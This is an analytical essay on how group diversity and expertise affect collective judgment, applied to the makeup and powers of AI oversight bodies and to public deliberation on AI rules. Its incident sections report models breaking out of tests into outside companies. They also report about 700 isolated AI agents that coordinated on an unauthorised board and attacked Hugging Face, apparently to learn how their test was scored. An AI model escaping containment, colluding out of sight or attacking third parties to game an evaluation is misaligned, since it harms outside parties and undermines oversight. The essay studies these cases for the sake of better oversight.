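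Groups that mixed different kinds of stakeholders produced models closer to the one scientists use to manage the whole ecosystem. The method of combining the maps also mattered. With a poor method, a varied group can end up with a tangle of arrows because it keeps everyone's mistakes along with their knowledge.

This is closer to estimation than to search, since the researchers pool the answers and participants don't have to persuade each other. It also can't show that stakeholders know more than experts, because the experts' model is the standard of comparison. The finding is that someone who needs local knowledge should ask several kinds of stakeholders. *Stakeholder diversity matters* reaches a similar conclusion about a bonefish fishery with little or no formal monitoring, where pooled estimates from diverse groups better described the state of the stock.

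A related study, *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders*, used the same kind of maps to check whether people with different roles in a fishery think about it differently. They did, so in this case recruiting by role also brings in cognitive diversity. But commercial fishers and managers deal with the fish in different ways every day, and it would be risky to expect traits less related to the problem to predict differences in thinking as well.

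### Forecasters and room planners

The strongest evidence for choosing able people comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office or a country leaving the eurozone. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. After each year, it picked the top 2% of its forecasters, called them "superforecasters" and put them in teams of about twelve.

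In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than the average of many people forecasting alone. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes, beat the ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Most superforecasters stayed near the top the following year, so they had expertise in the sense used here, unlike the best searchers on a random landscape, who were just lucky.

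Their success weakens Landemore's premise that nobody can tell in advance who will judge a new problem well. The organisers identified these people from their scores on earlier questions, and these forecasters then did well on new ones. But most questions concerned the next year or so, while many of the political decisions Landemore has in mind have effects that take at least five years to appear. Tetlock had found in earlier research that experts' political forecasts for five years ahead were little better than chance.

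Tetlock and Gardner say that they chose members of the elite teams for ability and that the teams turned out to be cognitively diverse anyway. They allow that choosing for diversity might have worked better, since the project never tested a team of superforecasters against one of equal size selected to think differently. Members of the elite teams also knew that they had been successful and had unusually keen colleagues, which may have made them work harder. The project shows that a group of the best forecasters can be very good at estimating, but it doesn't separate the effects of ability, diversity and motivation.

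The repliCATS project asks small groups to predict whether published findings will hold up when others repeat the studies. Members first judge alone, then discuss their reasons and judge again. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* notes that people's second judgments are usually more accurate. Ideally the groups would be diverse, but members also need to understand a field to assess its claims, and the project's researchers call the right balance between diversity and expertise "poorly understood".

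Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested group composition more directly, using a search task. People assigned students to rooms, aiming for the highest total score while obeying rules about who could live near whom. The researchers could make the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Everyone could see an assignment's score, so the task had the oracle that Hong and Page assume.

*Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,200 people in which groups tried more solutions and explored more widely than people working separately. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex tasks, but not on simple tasks, because members spent more time coordinating than they saved. The groups' solutions were still worse than those of the highest-scoring individuals.

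*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (2023) varied four things at once: the members' average skill, how much their skills differed, how well they read other people's emotions, and how much their thinking styles differed. Average skill mattered more than everything else combined. Differences in skill and the ability to read emotions also predicted performance, but differences in thinking style did not significantly predict it.

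This experiment compared diversity and ability more directly than most, and found that ability mattered more. However, people could show their skill on the same kind of problem before joining a group, which makes the experiment resemble the predictable landscapes on which the best searchers do well in a relay. A questionnaire about thinking style may also fail to measure what Hong and Page mean by a heuristic, because people's style may not predict which room swaps they try.

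### Are some groups generally smarter?

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether this is also true of groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation.

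This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the smartest member. It was more closely related to how well members read emotions in photographs of people's eyes, and groups scored lower when a few people did most of the talking. If this is right, an employer who selects each member by test score will miss much of what makes a group perform well.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither taking turns nor the number of women in the group had the predicted effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and argued that the tasks had too little in common to support the factor, and that groups making little effort on all the tasks could produce a similar pattern.

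*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) responded to such doubts by combining 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. This is far more data than the critics had. But Woolley is a co-author, and combining results from many similar short tasks can't remove a problem that the tasks share.

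Both sides of the dispute can accept that able members help, although the size of the effect varies a great deal between studies, and that a group can waste their ability by working together badly. Neither side's evidence is mainly about cognitive diversity. A group whose members take turns and read each other's faces will hear more of what they know, but it will still have a blind spot if they all know the same things.

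### Diversity in working teams

Laboratory groups usually meet once and have little to lose. For teams at work, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest summary. It combines 2,638 results from 615 reports, found through searches in 13 languages. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to adjust their methods to get a preferred answer.

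All three types of diversity correlated positively but very weakly with performance. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming both diversity and performance follow bell curves.

| Type of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with performance (95% interval) | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
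|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 (0.001 to 0.026) | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education, degree | 0.020 (0.001 to 0.039) | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Years in the job, function | 0.042 (0.025 to 0.058) | 51.3% |

An employer who knew only how diverse two teams were would pick the better-performing one hardly more often than by chance. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial, and all three correlations were clearly below that.

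The averages hide large differences between studies. Most correlations would be expected to fall between roughly −0.17 and +0.21. In one cited experiment, student teams that started real companies did better when members' cognitive abilities differed more, whatever their average ability. One study of American federal agencies linked ethnic diversity to better performance, and another linked it to worse.

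Some of this variation is what one would expect from the models. Cognitive and job-related diversity helped more on complex tasks. The overall correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for others. The correlation was also more positive in countries where people are less deferential to authority, perhaps because junior members there are more willing to contradict their boss. All of these average correlations were below 0.1.

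The result counts against consultants who promise that diversity will make every team perform better, but it is a poor test of Hong and Page's claim. About 60% of the "cognitive" results concern members' level of education or their degrees, which are at best indirect signs of how people search for solutions. Two people count as more diverse if one is a chemist and the other a physicist, but also if one has a bachelor's degree and the other a doctorate in the same subject. The studies also compare more diverse teams with less diverse ones, not random teams with teams of the best individuals, and nearly half of them concern managers.

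A straight-line correlation would also miss a benefit that rises and then falls as diversity increases. Wallrich and colleagues found 33 reports in English that tested for such a curve, and the most common finding was that moderate diversity was best. But only one of them properly tested whether performance falls at high diversity, so the curve is still mostly a guess.

Most of the studies only observe existing teams, so they don't establish causes either. A successful firm, for example, may find it easier to attract varied staff. Opinions about diversity may also bias the results. When people rated a team's performance, job-related diversity looked more beneficial, and demographic diversity less beneficial, than when researchers used an objective measure. Reports of significant harm from demographic diversity also appeared less often than statistically expected, so its true average may be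 even lower than 0.014.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the optimism of *Making better decisions in groups*, a review that recommends recruiting people who differ in identity, cognitive style and preferences. The review gives plausible reasons, such as that people with different pasts make fewer of the same mistakes. But the average team seems to lose about as much through friction and misunderstanding as it gains from avoiding shared mistakes. Average performance is also the wrong measure for a review panel, since a member who prevents one disaster in twenty years might never improve the yearly figures.

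### How Britain planned for the wrong pandemic

Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 shows how a shared blind spot can harm an institution. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, found that planners had concentrated on influenza and relied on a 2011 strategy they had never properly updated.

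The British government's National Risk Register of 2017 estimated that pandemic influenza might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but that an outbreak of some other new disease might kill up to 100. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Coronaviruses were already known in 2017, since SARS had spread to many countries in 2003 and MERS had caused deadly outbreaks from 2012.

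According to the inquiry, ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and challenged too little of it. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent, and few outsiders examined their work. The inquiry blamed "groupthink", a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in 1972 for the way a close group's wish to agree can stop it from considering alternatives.

Some of the missing knowledge was already available within government. In 2016, health officials held an exercise simulating a MERS outbreak in England, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that were among the most urgent in 2020. As in a hidden profile, some people had the relevant facts, but the facts didn't change the decision. Adding a coronavirus expert to a committee might therefore have helped less than a rule requiring ministers to answer the questions from the exercise.

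The inquiry recommended that governments regularly use red teams, groups that look for weaknesses in a plan. It said these teams should come from outside government and the civil service, and should examine the evidence and advice as well as the policies. It also called for an independent statutory body to assess how well the country is prepared, and for a large pandemic exercise at least every three years. Its second report, in November 2025, recommended choosing experts for the government's scientific emergency group through open recruitment.

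An inquiry has hindsight, and it can't rerun the planning with a different committee. Many other European countries with different advisers also planned mainly for influenza. South Korea was better prepared for a coronavirus, but that may be because it had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015 rather than because it had more varied advice. The report is good evidence that British planners shared a blind spot, but weaker evidence that red teams would have removed it.

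### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A committee that agrees too easily can ask one member to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority. This takes little effort and requires no new members. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with a choice task, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make the decisions harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the hidden facts are harder to find, and the study recommends the technique only for teams that are used to constructive criticism.

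People who really disagree seem to be more useful to a group than people assigned to disagree. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) gave 201 employees and managers a business decision in groups of three. The groups could ask for further articles, some supporting their preferred option and some opposing it. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly asked for supporting articles. Having one member who really preferred the other option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

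Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found something similar in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), which measured the thinking that a dissenter provoked. People who faced a sincere dissenter thought in more original ways, while those who faced someone playing a role tended to come up with more arguments for what they already believed. This may be because people know that a devil's advocate doesn't mean what she says, so they don't have to wonder whether she is right.

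Dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In a later hidden-profile experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members disagreed at the start chose the best job candidate more often than groups that initially agreed on a wrong one, even when no member had preferred the best candidate. The disagreement led them to discuss more of the facts. Stasser and Titus had expected the same effect but found no sign of it. In one version of their experiment, the way the facts were divided led some members towards B and others towards C, and only 12% of those groups chose A, the best candidate. However, they only arranged the facts to encourage disagreement, while the later study grouped people by their actual preferences.

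If a department lends its own officials to a red team for a month, they are little more than devil's advocates, because they have the same training and information as their colleagues and return to the same bosses afterwards. People from outside may sincerely hold a different view and know different things, which is closer to the dissent that worked best in these experiments. In Britain's case, that would have meant asking someone who had dealt with SARS in Hong Kong or MERS in Seoul to examine a plan for influenza, and requiring ministers to reply.

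## Who should sit on a body that oversees AI

A body that oversees AI has to answer several questions, and the people best at answering one may be poor at answering another. No known study compares AI oversight bodies that have different members, so any advice about who should sit on them is an inference from simulations of other problems, experiments with other tasks and a few real cases.

### Matching members to questions

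Suppose a company wants to release an AI model with a safeguard meant to stop it from helping anyone make poisons. A review panel has to ask whether the safeguard blocks the requests it should, whether the model could cause a new kind of harm, and whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Testers get clear feedback on whether the safeguard works as specified, because they soon know whether they have got round it. Skill at this probably carries over from one safeguard to the next, so a panel can choose testers the way the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters. The panel can give candidates safeguards with known weaknesses and keep the people who find the most. Average skill also mattered most in Almaatouq's room-assignment experiment, where feedback was just as clear.

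Variety still has some value here, because testers who all learned the same tricks will give up at the same point. Adding an unusual tester also carries little risk when the results are easy to check, since her failed attempts waste only time. A team of proven testers with one or two people from other trades seems sensible, and it resembles the mixture that did best in relays on smooth landscapes.

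Nobody has a track record of judging hazards without precedent. A person who is excellent at breaking safeguards may have no idea what happens when a hospital relies on a model and it fails. Landemore's claim that nobody can pick out the best judges in advance is most convincing for questions like this.

But members also have no sure way to check answers to these questions. If one member warns of a disaster, the others can't look up whether she is right, and the simulations in which random groups did well all assumed that they could. The better argument for variety here is that shared errors don't cancel out when judgments are combined, and it is supported by cases like Britain's, where planners prepared mainly for a flu pandemic before Covid.

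It is safer to choose experts from several largely unrelated fields, including some who know AI models well, than to draw members by lot. A lottery seldom picks people with rare knowledge, such as how power grids fail, so this argument doesn't support using one.

Choosing which risks to accept is partly a question of values. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing an AI model would speed up medical research but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident. An engineer may have helped estimate that chance, but her training doesn't settle whether to accept it. The people who would bear the risk have as good a claim to decide as she does, which is one reason some people want citizens' assemblies to have a say.

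A panel can deal with all three questions if it keeps them separate. An expert who calls a model "safe enough" is both estimating the danger and deciding how much danger is tolerable, so her colleagues should ask for the estimate on its own.

### The bodies that exist

Companies, governments and the United Nations have set up very different bodies. The table compares four of them as they stood in late 2026.

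| Body | Members | Who chooses them | What they work from | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five seats, one of them vacant in October | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Major decisions on which they advise the company | They elect and remove directors, who can stop a release |
| EU scientific panel | 60 independent experts | European Commission | Information that the EU's AI Office obtains or passes on | Nothing directly, but an alert allows the Commission to act |
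| EU advisory forum | 174 people from academia, civil society and industry | European Commission | Topics on which the AI Office wants advice | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | Existing research | Nothing |

The Trust is the only one of the four inside a company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission against its shareholders' returns. Anthropic describes the trustees as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four serving in October: the heads of a global health organisation and a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and Stubbs.

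This is a varied group, but none of these four careers is in AI safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), also thinks the Trust looks like a body for governance rather than AI safety. The lack of safety expertise would be a serious weakness in a panel that searched for flaws in models. It matters less if the trustees mainly choose directors, provided that some of the directors they choose have that expertise. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. The chief executive has experience of getting risky products approved, but neither member comes from AI research.

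The Trust's power is also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive and has to work through the directors it elects. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that under the new structure, the Trust alone elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee has to consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. If this account is right, the trustees can't be sure of a majority in a dispute with the founders.

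A vacancy can matter as much as the formal rules. Before the filing, the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. His vote would have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

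The EU's scientific panel has far more technical expertise. The European Commission chose its 60 members for their knowledge of areas such as model evaluation, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and unforeseen risks. Most work at universities. The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and some of its members may carry out evaluations themselves.

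The panel's voting rules are less well suited to finding blind spots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a formal alert about a dangerous model requires a simple majority, or 31 votes if everyone takes part. To ask a company for more information, a member needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 people, and the AI Office may still refuse.

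The Commission lists eight areas of expertise. If the 60 members were spread evenly among them, each area would have seven or eight specialists. Even if all the cyberattack specialists agreed, they could not issue an alert on their own, or request the documents that might persuade their colleagues. It makes sense to require fewer supporters for asking questions than for raising an alarm, because unnecessary questions do less harm. But a member who has noticed something nobody else has would still find it hard to get 20 supporters.

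The panel has had some influence without using these powers. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies risk fines if they answer such requests incorrectly, and that the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

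The 174 members of the EU's advisory forum differ in their interests as well as their knowledge. In November they elected two chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups, which then reported to the whole forum. This is a good way to collect ideas from so many people, and it resembles the simulations in which subgroups searched first and sent their results to a second body. But people who want different things may disagree about which idea is best, so the forum is better suited to showing what is at stake in a decision than to checking a safeguard.

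The UN's panel has the broadest membership but the least power. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* says its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They write an annual report analysing existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel therefore does not see hazards that appear only in a company's unpublished tests.

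In September 2026, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that evaluators from other organisations work inside AI companies, which would give outsiders closer access to the evidence. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as keeping its promise but making the essay's other proposals depend on the rest of the industry. Later in September, the Associated Press reported, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

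An embedded evaluator could see a problem months before the UN panel could read about it, but that doesn't give her the power to stop it. If she can report only to the managers whose product she is criticising, she is in the same position as the British officials who raised the right questions about quarantine in a 2016 exercise. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has an additional reason to keep quiet.

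### One contractor and two break-ins

In 2026, Meta and Google each reported that a model had broken into outside companies during tests, and both had run the tests with the same contractor, Irregular. This overlap suggests, but does not prove, that Irregular had a blind spot that it passed on to its clients.

Two incidents are weak evidence for this. A contractor that tests many powerful models will be involved in many failures, even if it is better than its competitors. Some models may also be so hard to contain that they would have escaped from anyone's tests, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Fair investigators would compare how often models escaped from Irregular's tests and from similar tests by others, and check whether the same mistaken assumption led to both incidents.

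Sharing a contractor, even a very good one, changes how failures are distributed. Suppose four companies each commission a test, and any contractor has a 10% chance of overlooking a way out that the model then uses. The table compares four independent contractors with a single contractor that uses the same set-up for all four companies.

| | Four contractors | One shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
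| Average number of break-ins | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one break-in | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four models break out | 0.01% | 10% |

Sharing a contractor is safer if a single break-in would be disastrous, and more dangerous if society could cope with one break-in but not with four at once. A shared contractor can also correct its mistake for all its clients after the first incident, if the affected client tells it what happened and the others pause their tests.

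The same contractor may also overlook a dangerous ability in every model it tests. Giving each company a different evaluator wouldn't solve this, because each model would still have only one. To find what the first evaluator missed, a second one has to examine the same model, preferably with a different method. Similarly, if all six companies in the White House accord hired one auditor, its oversights would affect all of them, but if each hired a different auditor, the auditors wouldn't check each other's work.

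### Three reports on one attack

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident.

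OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the attack to the company's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

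This finding affects what a company should do next. Guarding the answers better might be enough if the agents had broken in only to get them. But if they broke in to learn how the scoring worked, other tests could lead to similar attacks even when there are no answers to steal. An investigator who asked only which systems had broken in would not have learned why they did it.

Members of the European panel contributed to questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. A regulator naturally asks whether an incident is part of a pattern, which a team investigating one attack may never consider.

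The three reports may not be independent checks. If METR and Redwood worked only from records that OpenAI supplied, all three would miss whatever those records left out. Hugging Face had its own records and was the first to tell the public. An oversight body should therefore make it easy for people outside the company to report what a model has done to them, and not rely only on its own members to notice.

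### A nine-seat panel

Suppose a panel of nine people reviews a release. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model can have seven types of serious flaw, and a member who can examine a type finds a real flaw of that type 60% of the time, independently of the other members. One possible panel is the nine people with the highest scores on a test of finding security flaws. The other is nine people from different fields.

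| Type of flaw | Top scorers who can examine it | Missed by the top scorers | Members of the mixed panel who can examine it | Missed by the mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps criminals break into computers | 9 | under 0.1% | Security tester, fraud investigator, grid operator | 6% |
| Acts outside its permitted limits | 9 | under 0.1% | Security tester, AI safety researcher, air accident investigator | 6% |
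| Passed only because the test was faulty | 4 | 3% | AI safety researcher, statistician | 16% |
| Helps someone make a biological weapon | 1 | 40% | Biosecurity specialist, infectious disease doctor | 16% |
| Manipulates its users | 1 | 40% | Fraud investigator, consumer protection officer | 16% |
| Fails when a vital service depends on it | 0 | 100% | Infectious disease doctor, grid operator | 16% |
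| Causes harm that the company can't reverse | 0 | 100% | Air accident investigator, consumer protection officer | 16% |

If all seven types are equally common, the top scorers miss 40% of flaws and the mixed panel misses 13%. The top scorers have more knowledge in total, with 24 areas of competence to the mixed panel's 16, counting each type that each member can examine. But most of those 24 are in the same two types. Even if the top scorers caught every flaw they were able to examine, they would still miss 29%.

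The top scorers are the better choice if more than about 86% of flaws belong to the first two types. This may well be true of a model that only writes software. Whoever appoints the panel therefore needs some idea of what could go wrong, and may need to choose different members for a different product.

Each panel member should first examine the evidence alone and, before seeing anyone else's findings, submit in writing what she found, how sure she is and what test would settle the matter. This makes every finding available when the discussion starts, whereas the groups Stasser and Titus studied often never heard facts that only one member knew. The chair should then begin with findings that only one person made, because the group would otherwise spend most of its time on what everybody already knows.

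People give less weight to facts that contradict their first impression, so even a written finding may not get a fair hearing. For each finding, the chair could ask a member who disagrees to write a response, and keep the item open until that member has written it.

Before the discussion, the panel should also check that it has someone able to examine each type of flaw. If it doesn't, it needs another member or an outside adviser before it can decide. Members may claim to know more than they do, so it is better to test them on old cases with known flaws. The list will also lack any type of flaw that nobody has thought of, and even a listed danger may get too little attention, as new diseases other than influenza did in Britain's risk register. Asking each member to add one type of flaw missing from the list would help a little.

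The panel also has to decide in advance how many objections stop a release. Suppose each member of the mixed panel wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases, and members never persuade each other.

| Rule | Flawed releases let through | Sound releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 13% | 37% |
| Two must object | 56% | 7% |
| Three must object | 94% | 0.8% |
| Five must object (a majority) | 100% | under 0.01% |
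| One objection leads to an examination, which decides | 22% | 4% |

Majority rule never stops a flawed release here, because at most three members can see any given flaw. Real members would persuade some colleagues, so majority rule would do better in practice. But the panel's decision would then depend on how persuasive the fraud investigator is as well as whether she is right.

Under the last rule, any member can halt a release by naming a specific flaw. An expert from outside the panel then examines the objection. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the expert reaches the right answer nine times out of ten. This rule is better than requiring two objections on both measures, but it delays 37% of sound releases while an objection is examined. It therefore makes sense if an examination takes a week, but much less sense if it takes a year.

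### More choices than release or not

A company will often ask the panel whether it may release the model. If the panel considers only yes or no, it loses most of what a varied group can contribute to a search, because there are no other options to find. This is a practical counterpart to Weymark's proof that Hong and Page's theorem cannot apply to two options.

Suppose the panel can put the benefits and the expected harm of each option on a common scale.

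| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to 200 vetted organisations | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, but no hospitals until a trial is finished | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A panel that always votes correctly but votes only on the first two options achieves a value of 0, while a less reliable panel that thinks of the last option can achieve 4. The infectious disease doctor may be undecided about whether to release the model, so her vote adds little. But she knows what could go wrong in a hospital, and she can turn the third option into the fourth.

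The panel should therefore ask for other options along with the written findings, and vote only after discussing them. A company might treat this as a negotiation that always ends in some form of release, so "no release" has to stay on the list until the end. Members must also be able to object to each new option, just as they could to the original.

### Objections to a mixed panel

The evidence about a model may include trade secrets or instructions for a weapon, and every additional reader could leak it. If each member independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is about 9% with nine members and 45% with sixty. This is a good argument for a small panel. It also supports showing the most dangerous details only to members who need them, though doing so creates a hidden profile within the panel.

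A body that oversees AI may have to keep evidence secret, but that doesn't justify keeping its rules secret. A few days before Anthropic's filing, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Outsiders can't judge whether a body could stop a dangerous release unless they know its powers. Members of the EU panel keep what they learn confidential, but the panel's powers are set out in published law, and it publishes its opinions and its members' interests.

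Large public bodies have more trouble acting quickly. The Commission invited applications for its scientific panel in June 2025 and appointed the members a year later. In late November 2026 the members were still deciding on the scope of their first work. The UN's panel may take even longer to agree on anything difficult. UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) notes that the panel's large and diverse membership and growing geopolitical tensions could make consensus hard to reach, although a UN official replied that scientists cooperated even during the Cold War.

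A company with a competitor close behind won't wait a year for advice, but most of the delay in the European case came from setting up the panel, not from the variety of its members. Once appointed, nine people can write their findings in the same few days. The EU panel met about the escaped models when its other work had barely begun.

Members can also grow too close to the company they oversee. Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. However, Anthropic has a say in who joins them, and in August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. His move doesn't show that he was lenient as a trustee, and he may bring the Trust's concerns into the company's management. But trustees who know that a senior job may follow have a reason to avoid making enemies at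 the company. A waiting period of a few years between the two roles would reduce this problem.

A company can capture its overseers without offering them jobs or money, because people who spend their days with its staff may come to see its risks as the staff do. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps speaks of Silicon Valley "echo chambers" whose members really believe they are working for the good of humanity. An embedded evaluator is especially exposed to this influence. Replacing her regularly would help, but each replacement has to learn how the company works.

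Outsiders can be useful on the panel even if, as critics may also object, they can't follow all the evidence. A grid operator can't tell whether a test of a model's hacking skills was well designed, but her task is to say what the model could do to a power grid. The AI safety researcher can tell her whether the model is capable of it. Both need enough time to explain their work to each other, because an objection that rests on a misunderstanding wastes everyone's time. Some candidates who are excellent in their own field will be bad at explaining it, and the panel can find out which ones by having candidates review an old case together before it appoints them.

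The last worry is that a panel's diversity may be superficial. The EU panel may have at most three members from any one country, and the Commission preferred the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified. The United Nations reports that its panel has 19 women and 21 men. Balancing nationality and gender may make the panels more legitimate to the countries they serve, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't ensure that members think differently.

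Separate panels can also share members. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and was elected co-chair of the UN one. One shared member does little harm and may carry useful information between them. But if many of the same people sat on every panel, agreement between the panels would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

A panel can test whether its members notice different flaws by hiding known ones in some of the cases it reviews and recording who finds which. If the grid operator finds flaws that nobody else does, she belongs on the panel, even if she finds the fewest overall. If she finds only flaws that the security tester also finds, the panel should look for someone else. If the others ignore the flaws she finds, replacing her won't help, because the problem is how the panel treats her findings.

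## Public deliberation as a part of AI oversight

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now", which called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for the benefit of society. A month later, Landemore objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the signatories mentioned society only as a beneficiary. She wants the public to help write a global constitution for AI that sets out what people want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it.

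### Three tiers and two reasons

Landemore doesn't know how much time there is, so she proposes a fast process that slower ones can later correct.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what they want. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, and no government can reach so many people at once. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months. They could keep each region's results separate, because people in some places may care most about privacy and people in others more about economic development.

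In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and could correct its reasoning and replace its recommendations. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, compares this to Engaged California, a platform on which the state government hosts discussions of AI's effects on work and society. Gardels edits the magazine that published Landemore's essay.

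The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore compares the final constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments and campaigners could appeal to it, although no court could enforce it. She expects that a country or company that ignored it would damage its reputation.

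She gives two reasons for all this. One is legitimacy, since people deserve a say in a technology that will disrupt their lives. This reason doesn't depend on cognitive diversity, and it would hold even if public involvement made the rules slightly worse. But legitimacy requires that the participants represent the public and that someone take their conclusions seriously.

The other reason is that a group with more kinds of people will notice more. Landemore (2025) argues in *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* that assemblies chosen by lot minimise lawmakers' blind spots, because their members have lived more varied lives than elected politicians. This reason does depend on cognitive diversity, and it applies mainly to the second and third tiers, where participants can build on each other's ideas. In the first tier, each person talks only to a chatbot, so an unusual idea can help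 only if the model that writes the draft identifies it as useful.

A random group of 5,000 people will almost certainly include someone with an experience that only one person in 1,000 has had, so a search for overlooked problems seldom needs a billion participants. Asking a billion people makes more sense as a way to give everyone a say.

### What the pilots tested

Landemore tells the companies that their own pilots have shown that parts of her plan can work. None of the pilots required a company to do what the participants wanted.

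| Pilot | Participants | Contact between participants | What it measured | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Voted on each other's statements | Support for each statement, and the behaviour of a model trained on the result | Trained an experimental model |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Varied between ten teams | Varied | Mostly support and perceived fairness | Set up an internal team |
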